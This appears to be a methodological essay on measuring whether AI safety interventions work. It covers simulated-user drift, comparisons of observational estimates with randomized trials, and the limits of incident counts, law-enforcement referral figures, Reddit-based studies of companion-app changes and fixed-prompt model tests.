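Suppose two chatbots are equally safe. With either one, simulated users with a history of self-harm come to harm 20% of the time, and other users 2% of the time. The first chatbot asks about past crises, which leads the simulator to give half of that chatbot's users a history of self-harm. The second doesn't ask, and only 20% of its users have one. The overall harm rates are 11% and 5.6%, so the first chatbot looks about twice as dangerous. In a real randomized trial, its questions could not have changed users' histories, though they might have revealed more cases of past self-harm.

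Negative controls can detect this kind of drift, because a conversation shouldn't change a person's race or citizenship. In one experiment, simulated users discussed a book or film with a chatbot that was biased either for or against it. In another, they read a statement for or against making immigration enforcement a priority. Most tests gave each of 100 personas 30 trials under both conditions. When the researchers then asked the simulated users about their race, citizenship and political views, the answers differed substantially between conditions for many models. Small differences would appear by chance even without drift. Fixed traits such as race make better controls than political views, which a persuasive statement might change in a real person.

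The proposed remedy is to ask the simulated users for more details, add the same details to the persona under both conditions and run the experiment again. In the immigration survey, this eventually reduced drift, although adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased it for several models. Questions related to the topic helped more. In the book and film conversations, drift fell for many models but barely changed for others, particularly GPT-OSS-20B. Longer personas can make the simulated population less varied, and removing drift doesn't make simulated people react as real ones would.

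Simulated users can still help a company find conversations that go wrong after several messages, since a bad reply is worth knowing about even if a simulated user prompted it. It is harder to justify using them to estimate how much harm an intervention prevents. A company could first simulate an intervention that it has already tested in a randomized trial and check whether the simulation produces the same effect estimate as the trial.

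## How often do observational estimates match randomized experiments?

The most direct way to test an observational method is to estimate an effect that a randomized experiment has also measured. The analyst makes the estimate from observational data, without using the experiment's result, and then compares the two. Researchers have done this hundreds of times for drugs and online advertising.

Observational and experimental estimates may differ because of hidden confounding, but also because of chance, or because the two studies covered different people or measured the outcome differently. Agreement can also be misleading, because two errors may cancel out or the experiment may have been too small to show that the observational estimate was wrong.

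### A job-training program

In 1986, Robert LaLonde tested the observational methods of his day on an American job-training program for people with very poor employment prospects. The program had picked its trainees at random, so LaLonde knew that training had raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. He then replaced the randomized control group with men from two national surveys. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that the new estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, as if training had reduced earnings. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in deciding which estimate to believe.

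The men in the surveys were very different from the trainees. In 1975, before the training, average earnings were about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 for the men in the experiment.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They kept only the trainees whose 1974 earnings were on record, used propensity scores to find similar men in the surveys, and came close to the experimental result. But restricting the sample also changed the experimental result they were trying to match, which was $1,794 for this smaller group, about twice LaLonde's figure.

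Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data with modern methods. Once they ensured that the groups overlapped, the methods gave similar estimates. But placebo tests, which check for an "effect" on earnings from before the training, generally suggested that hidden differences between the groups remained. The match with the experiment may therefore have been partly luck, and an analyst without the experiment would have had good reason to distrust the estimates.

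### Drug trials and insurance records

The RCT-DUPLICATE project used the methods of target trial emulation to imitate 32 drug trials with American insurance records. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report the results. The team registered each protocol before analyzing outcomes and used propensity scores to balance more than 100 patient characteristics. It measured agreement in several ways:

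| | All 32 trials | 16 closer emulations | 16 looser emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

In the last row, two estimates count as agreeing if their difference divided by its standard error is between −1.96 and 1.96. The first row is the least reliable, because removing one or two unusual trials could lower the overall correlation to 0.44.

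The looser emulations often estimated a different effect from the trial. Several trials of drugs for asthma and chronic lung disease required patients to stop their usual medication when the trial began, which can temporarily worsen the disease. Doctors rarely stop patients' medication this way in ordinary practice. In one of these trials, the treatment reduced the risk of the main outcome by 15%, but the estimate from insurance records was a 13% increase. Confounding may also have contributed to the difference, since doctors could have given the stronger treatment to sicker patients.

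Three other emulations show clearer signs of confounding. The trials compared a diabetes drug with a placebo, while the emulations replaced the placebo with a much cheaper class of drugs. The trials found almost no effect on cardiovascular risk, with hazard ratios of 0.98 to 1.02. The emulations, which used insurance records, estimated hazard ratios of 0.81 to 0.90, and all three confidence intervals excluded 1. Wang and Schneeweiss had expected confounding here because insurance records contain little information about patients' wealth. Wealth could also confound a company's comparison of subscribers who pay for a safer model with people who use the free one.

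In the 29 comparisons that the study reports as ratios, adjustment reduced the median gap between the insurance-record estimate and the trial estimate from a factor of 1.31 to 1.13, and it brought 21 of the 29 estimates closer to the trial's. But the median drug effect in the trials was only a factor of 1.19, so the remaining gap, some of which is due to chance, was more than half the size of a typical effect.

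The project also tested the kind of control outcomes described in the previous section, and 83% of them came out as expected. But these controls missed most of the emulations that went wrong. Six emulations differed from their trials by more than chance would easily explain, and in five of those the control outcome came out as expected. One reason is that a control can't show that a study answers a different question from the trial.

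RCT-DUPLICATE probably makes observational research look more accurate than it usually is. The team chose trials it could plausibly imitate with insurance records, and it defined a "close" emulation only after the fact. It also knew the results of all but two trials in advance. Those two were still running, and their results later agreed with the team's estimates on all three yes-or-no measures. Agreement was easy to reach for one of them, because its confidence interval ran from a 41% reduction in risk to a 179% increase.

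A larger review found weaker agreement overall, but again found better agreement for close emulations. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 closer pairs. The emulations were almost unbiased on average, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which draws on 29 earlier reviews, also found little average difference between observational and randomized results, yet it classed 43% of the individual differences as extreme.

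### Advertising on Facebook

Observational estimates can be inaccurate even on online platforms, which record far more about their users than insurers do. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) studied 15 advertising experiments on Facebook, each with a random control group that never saw the ad. The researchers set this group aside and compared eligible users who saw the ad with eligible users who didn't. In half of the experiments, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three, whichever method they used.

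Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the test on 663 experiments, using deep learning to fit models with over 5,000 recorded features, including users' interests, activity and past purchases. The table shows results for the better of their two methods, a form of doubly robust estimation. "Lift" is the percentage increase in an action among people who saw the ad, compared with what they would have done without it.

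| Action | Median lift in the experiments | Median error of the observational estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 28% | 115 percentage points |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the cart | 19% | 107 percentage points |
| Final steps, such as buying | 6% | 62 percentage points |

In the 2022 preprint of *Close Enough?*, adjustment improved on a raw comparison in about four out of five cases. But the adjusted estimate still differed significantly from the experimental one in 75% of cases.

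People see an ad only if they visit Facebook, and frequent visitors tend to do more of everything online, including shopping. Facebook's software then preferentially shows the ad to users who seem likely to respond, based on predictions that change from moment to moment. Each ad must also outbid the other ads competing for that user at that moment. Facebook recorded some of its predictions but not the full details of every auction, which would take an immense amount of storage. Gordon and colleagues therefore consider the errors "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem.'" In the earlier study of 15 experiments, they calculated that removing the bias would sometimes require an unobserved variable with more explanatory power than all the recorded variables combined.

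### Links shared by friends

A different comparison at Facebook was much more successful. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied whether people share a link because they have seen a friend share it. In the experiment, Facebook hid a random selection of friends' links from users' feeds. Users shared a link 0.130% of the time if they saw that a friend had shared it and 0.019% of the time if Facebook hid it, so seeing it made them 6.8 times as likely to share. The researchers then replaced the randomized control group with users who hadn't seen a friend share the link for ordinary reasons:

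| Adjusted for | Estimated effect | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 times as likely | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 times | 231% |
| General features and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 times | 71% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 times | 31% |
| All 3,719 variables | 7.4 times | 10% |

Adjusting for one well-chosen measure, a person's past sharing from the same newspaper, reduced bias more than adjusting for thousands of others. Someone who often shares articles from a particular newspaper probably has friends who do so too, and may well have found the article without them. Past sharing captures much of this common interest, while age and gender capture almost none of it. Eckles and Bakshy warn that the approach may work less well for rare or new behaviors, because few people have a relevant history.

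An error of a given size matters more when the true effect is small. A 10% error barely changes the conclusion when the true ratio is 6.8. But if an ad increases purchases by 6%, the true ratio is 1.06, and overestimating it by 10% would make the increase look nearly three times as large. The advertising studies therefore needed much greater accuracy than the study of shared links, but their errors were larger.

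### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, surveyed over 4,000 users, and ran a 28-day randomized trial with nearly 1,000 people. The log analysis and the trial estimate different things, so comparing their results doesn't test whether observational estimates match randomized ones.

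The log analysis measured how often emotional cues appear and whose conversations contain them, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues. The trial measured how people's well-being changed under different experimental settings of ChatGPT, and found that the effect of voice conversations depended on factors such as people's initial emotional state and how long they used the chatbot. The log results could be correct whether voice conversations helped people, harmed them or had no effect, so neither the analysis nor the trial can confirm the other.

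Findings about the amount of use can be observational even when they come from a randomized trial. A trial may randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot but let them choose how long to talk. Those who talk longest may have been lonelier from the start, which could explain a link between long use and poor well-being.

To make the two parts comparable, OpenAI could follow people who start using voice on their own and similar people who keep typing. Both groups would fill in the trial's questionnaires at the start and after 28 days. OpenAI could then compare the adjusted difference between the groups with the trial's result. This would test how well OpenAI's logs account for people's reasons for choosing voice, which a test on simulated users, such as Tribbia's, can't do.

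### Which of these cases do AI logs resemble?

Chatbot logs have some of the strengths of the data on shared links. They contain a detailed history of each user's behavior, and past requests for help with hacking probably predict future ones well. Text can also show what a person wants more directly than clicks and likes do.

The behavior that safety teams care about most is usually rare. Suppose 100 of a million users want help with an attack, and only five of them have asked for anything similar before. Past requests can't distinguish the other 95 from ordinary users. People who plan to do harm also have a reason to hide it, unlike most shoppers. Intent then affects both who gets the intervention and who causes harm, but the logs may contain little evidence of it.

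The best reason for optimism is that software often decides which users or messages get a safety intervention, which is an advantage over medicine and job training. A doctor may respond to how frail a patient looks without recording it, but a router can use only its inputs. If the log stores those inputs exactly as they were, the analyst knows everything that influenced the decision. If the router also makes some of its choices at random and logs the probabilities, the analyst doesn't even need to model the inputs.

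However, software also chose who saw the Facebook ads, and the estimates were still poor. An automated rule makes the analysis easier only if the company keeps the rule's inputs, including risk scores and model settings that it might otherwise overwrite. The rule also has to leave some overlap between treated and untreated cases, which a fixed cutoff doesn't.

Differences in how much people use a product can cause confounding even when messages are assigned to models at random. Suppose a router sends a random 1% of messages to a safer model. Someone who sends 10 messages has a 10% chance of reaching the safer model at least once, and someone who sends 200 has an 87% chance. Comparing users who reached it with users who didn't would mostly compare heavy users with light ones, and heavy users have more opportunities to come to harm. Comparing individual replies avoids this problem, but it doesn't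 measure what happens to users over weeks.

Estimates for routers and filters could therefore be more accurate than those for Facebook ads, provided that the company logs every input and similar cases sometimes get different treatment. Warnings that reviewers choose to send and safety features that users switch on are more like the ads or the job training LaLonde studied, so the relatively good results from medicine may not carry over to them. Wang, Tang and colleagues excluded behavioral and policy interventions from their review because they are hard to standardize and measure, and account warnings are more like such interventions than like drugs.

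How much accuracy a company needs depends on how well the safeguard works. The table shows what would happen if an estimate of a filter's effect were wrong by the same factor, in either direction, as a typical estimate in these comparisons:

| Size of error | A filter that halves harm would seem to | A filter that cuts harm by 10% would seem to |
|---|---|---|
| Shared links, all variables (factor of 1.10) | Cut it by 45% to 54% | Cut it by 1% to 18% |
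| Drug trials (1.13) | Cut it by 44% to 56% | Change it by anything from a 20% cut to a 2% rise |
| Facebook ads, final steps (about 1.58) | Cut it by 21% to 68% | Change it by anything from a 43% cut to a 43% rise |

An error typical of the Facebook ad estimates wouldn't hide the benefit of a filter that halves harm, but half of those estimates had larger errors. If a filter cuts harm by only 10%, even errors as small as those in the drug comparisons could reverse the conclusion.

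None of these comparisons used chatbot logs, so a company would do better to measure its own errors. It could put a small, randomly chosen share of users in an experiment that assigns warnings at random, and let reviewers decide as usual for everyone else. Analysts who hadn't seen the experiment's results would then estimate the warning's effect from the second group. Psychologists have used this design with a few hundred students, but Eckles and Bakshy point out that those studies were too small to detect bias reliably. A large chatbot company could include far more people and repeat the test for several kinds of warning to learn how large its errors usually are.

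## What can outsiders estimate without a company's logs?

Researchers, journalists and regulators who can't see deployment logs have to rely on reported incidents, totals companies choose to publish, public posts, national statistics and their own tests of the models. These sources can show that a product fails in a particular way or that a change upset its users, but rarely how much harm a safety intervention prevented.

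### Counts without a denominator

Civil society groups compile several public databases of AI incidents from public sources, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) explain in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. A single well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen, but a count of incidents isn't a harm rate. Suppose a database lists 60 incidents for a chatbot with 300 million users and 20 for one with 20 million. The smaller chatbot has five times as many listed incidents per user, despite its lower count.

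Publicity also affects the number of reports. News coverage of a lawsuit, for example, can lead people to report a larger share of harmful events, so that number may rise even while harm falls.

Counts of a company's own actions depend on its policies too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no number of users and no breakdown by type of threat. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, trained staff review them, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Ignoring mistaken flags, the count is therefore:

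referrals = accounts discussing serious violence × share flagged × share of flagged accounts that meet the criteria

Suppose 2,000 accounts discuss serious violence in three months, OpenAI flags 20% of them, and 25% of the flagged accounts meet its criteria for referral. OpenAI would then make 100 referrals. If it loosens the criteria so that 50% of the flagged accounts meet them, referrals double to 200 without any change in what users do.

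OpenAI has loosened its referral criteria. In February 2026, O'Leary told the Canadian government that the criteria now allow for users who don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She also wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's account, which it banned in June 2025 without a referral. Referrals could therefore be higher than in early 2025 without any increase in violent use.

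OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots. One of the two news reports it links to describes a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, and he denies guilt. His arrest and release don't show what he would have done without the referral.

A new detection tool can also change a count. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for the first half of 2026, but gives no rate. In November, OpenAI released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Switching tools could almost halve the number of flags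 even if the amount of abuse stayed the same. On the same day, OpenAI announced warnings that interrupt attempts to find such material and pause the account for 24 hours. If the company introduces both changes together, outsiders can't tell from the number of flags whether the warnings worked.

### Replika, Character.AI and Grok

When a company changes a product on a known date, outsiders can treat the change as a natural experiment. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 posts in Replika communities on Reddit from January and February:

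| | Before February 3 | From February 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 | 6.2 times as many |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 | 2.5 times as many |
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 | 4.0 times as many |
| Negative share of all posts | 25% | 38% | Up 13 points |

The number of negative posts rose sixfold, but much of that increase came from people posting more, so the study compared the daily share of posts that were negative. The average share rose by 11 percentage points. It fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points around a different Replika update. Difference-in-differences therefore gives an effect of 12 points with the first comparison and 15 with the second.

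The comparison with 2022 makes a seasonal explanation unlikely, but it can't separate the effect of losing the feature from that of news about the Italian order, which came at the same time. In March, Replika let its earlier users restore the feature, so a study of posts around that date could test the feature's effect again.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the removal led to mourning and worse mental health. The posts are good evidence that it distressed some people, but they don't show how many. Only 3,784 people wrote them, about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active users the paper attributes to Replika. The posts also don't show whether the change protected minors, which was the regulator's concern, because a child who never sees a sexual message has no reason to post about it.

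In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions. Half were for safety or regulatory reasons. The researchers modeled 19 of these 30 changes with an interrupted time series, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used three communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to help account for wider trends. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change, as did the emotional intensity of language about grief.

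This average probably overstates the effect of a typical update. The researchers listed a change only if users lost access altogether or there was documented evidence of a negative reaction, so they selected events partly on the outcome. The labels may also have picked up something other than personal risk. After Replika's change, for example, moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, and an automated classifier might count those posts as suicidal expression.

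The list includes Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. The company announced the ban in October 2025, to take effect by late November, and limited these users to two hours a day in the meantime. Do and colleagues cite research that found the loss of access highly distressing for some users. Their main results are averages over many events, so they don't show the effect of this one. They also can't show whether the ban made teenagers safer.

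An outsider could study that with hospital records, by comparing the change in self-harm among 17-year-olds with the change among 18-year-olds. The two groups share most outside influences, but only the 17-year-olds lost access. The restriction was introduced gradually, which would blur its starting date, and some 17-year-olds would have claimed to be adults or moved to another app.

Grok isn't among the general-purpose assistants that Do and colleagues list, but outsiders could study its early 2026 restrictions on image generation with a different design. Grok answers many requests publicly on the social network X, so outsiders could sample requests from before and after the restrictions and compare the share that produced a prohibited image. They couldn't see requests that moved to Grok's private app or to other image generators. If the restrictions followed a surge of abuse, part of any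 later fall in the share would also be regression to the mean.

### Why national statistics hide the effect

Suppose a country records 50,000 hospital visits for self-harm a year, and 1% of them involve a particular chatbot. A safeguard that prevents a fifth of those 500 visits lowers the national total by 100. If the visits are independent, the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of √50,000, or about 224, which is more than twice the safeguard's effect.

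More years of data help only slowly. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level, the analyst needs this many years before the safeguard and as many after it:

years = 7.84 × (yearly events before + yearly events after) / (events prevented per year)²

The table applies the formula to the whole country, to a group that uses the chatbot heavily, and to events in which investigators recorded that the chatbot was involved.

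| Events counted | Per year | Involving the chatbot | Prevented per year | Years needed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 50,000 | 500 | 100 | 78 |
| Heavy-use group | 2,000 | 400 | 80 | 5 |
| Chatbot recorded as involved | 500 | 500 | 100 | 0.7 |

The first row is optimistic, because real totals also change for reasons other than chance. A 1% rise caused by an economic downturn would add 500 events, five times what the safeguard prevents. A year of national data with no fall is therefore almost no evidence that a safeguard failed.

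Recording whether a chatbot was involved makes the problem far easier, but only if investigators do it consistently. Suppose the safeguard reduces the number of cases involving a chatbot from 500 in one year to 400 in the next. If investigators record the chatbot's involvement in 50% of those cases in the first year and, after some publicity, 62.5% in the second, they will count 250 in both years and miss the decline.

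### Had GPT models lost their empathy?

Outsiders can avoid these problems if they only want to know how a model replies, because they can send the same prompts to the old and new versions. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o, thousands of users complained that newer models had lost its empathy. In March, Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the claim. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each with ten fixed user messages, and ran each one five times with three models. A language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

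| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy weren't statistically significant, but the other two rows showed clear changes in opposite directions. Averages over whole conversations hid some of the largest gaps. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, the score for avoiding unsafe advice was 9.68 for GPT-4o and 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. These individual results are less certain than the averages because there were only five runs per model.

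The test provides evidence against a large loss of empathy as the grader measured it. If we treat each model's 70 conversations as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.33. But the grader comes from a company the first author founded, and nobody had yet validated it against human experts. It might give high scores to stock phrases of sympathy that users find cold.

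The users may also have noticed a loss that the test didn't cover. Keeman and Keeman tested the models through OpenAI's API, with a short system prompt and no memory of earlier chats. They used GPT-5-mini instead of the full-size GPT-5, and their user messages were scripted, so they didn't respond to what the model said. They suggest that users perceived the change in how the models handle crises and advice as lost empathy, but they didn't ask any users.

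Outsiders can send the same fixed prompts to two models to find out whether they answer differently, but this method, like replay, doesn't show what people do afterwards. Invented prompts also don't show how often conversations like them occur. Public collections such as WildChat contain more natural prompts, but these are an imperfect substitute for a company's current traffic. Outsiders also need access to the old model. GPT-4o was still available to developers when Keeman and Keeman ran their test, but companies eventually switch old models off.

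### What companies would need to disclose

Official guidance doesn't yet fill these gaps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It identifies poor sharing of incident information as a problem and relays repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, but it doesn't set disclosure rules.

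*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system like those for harmful side effects of drugs. The rules would have to specify who reports which events, when and to whom, what information to include, and what penalties and protections apply. The paper recommends mandatory reports for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. Mandatory reporting would reduce the influence of publicity on what gets reported, but a company that looked harder for severe events would still report more of them.

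Stein and colleagues suggest that governments also request the number of users and the volume of use, including by region and sector. Combined with incident reports, these figures would give rates. Estimating the effect of an intervention requires more:

| Data | Purpose | Main objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominators: monthly users and conversations by country and age group | Turning counts into rates | Competitors learn where the product sells | Publish broad groups after six months |
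| Change dates for models, filters, policies and graders | Finding other changes that could explain the result | Abusers learn when to test a new filter | Publish after a short delay |
| Rollout rules: who got the change first, and why | Choosing a fair comparison group | Exact thresholds help people evade filters | Show thresholds only to vetted researchers |
| Stable graders: one grader for both periods, with its error rates for each model | Separating a change in harm from a change in measurement | Users expect their conversations to stay private | The company publishes totals, and an auditor checks a sample |

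Privacy is a strong reason to withhold conversations but not monthly totals, as long as the company merges groups small enough to identify someone. Companies have a stronger commercial reason to withhold detailed figures by country or industry. Giving these figures to a regulator in confidence would protect the company, but Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality has led to conflicts between commercial activity and public safety in other industries. They also note that if disclosure is voluntary, the companies that share the most may not be typical.

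OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to particular metrics. The first report will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI announced it on October 30, along with safeguards that were due to start a few weeks after the announcement. A single six-month total would therefore mix conversations from before and after the safeguards began.

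Separate monthly figures for teenagers and adults would be much more informative. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that one of the new safeguards withholds practical information about weapons from teenagers only. Adults could therefore serve as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis. But OpenAI has also strengthened its age-prediction system, which moves users into the teenage group as it picks up new signals. Unless the company counts each user in their pre-launch group, part of the measured change will come from users who switched groups.
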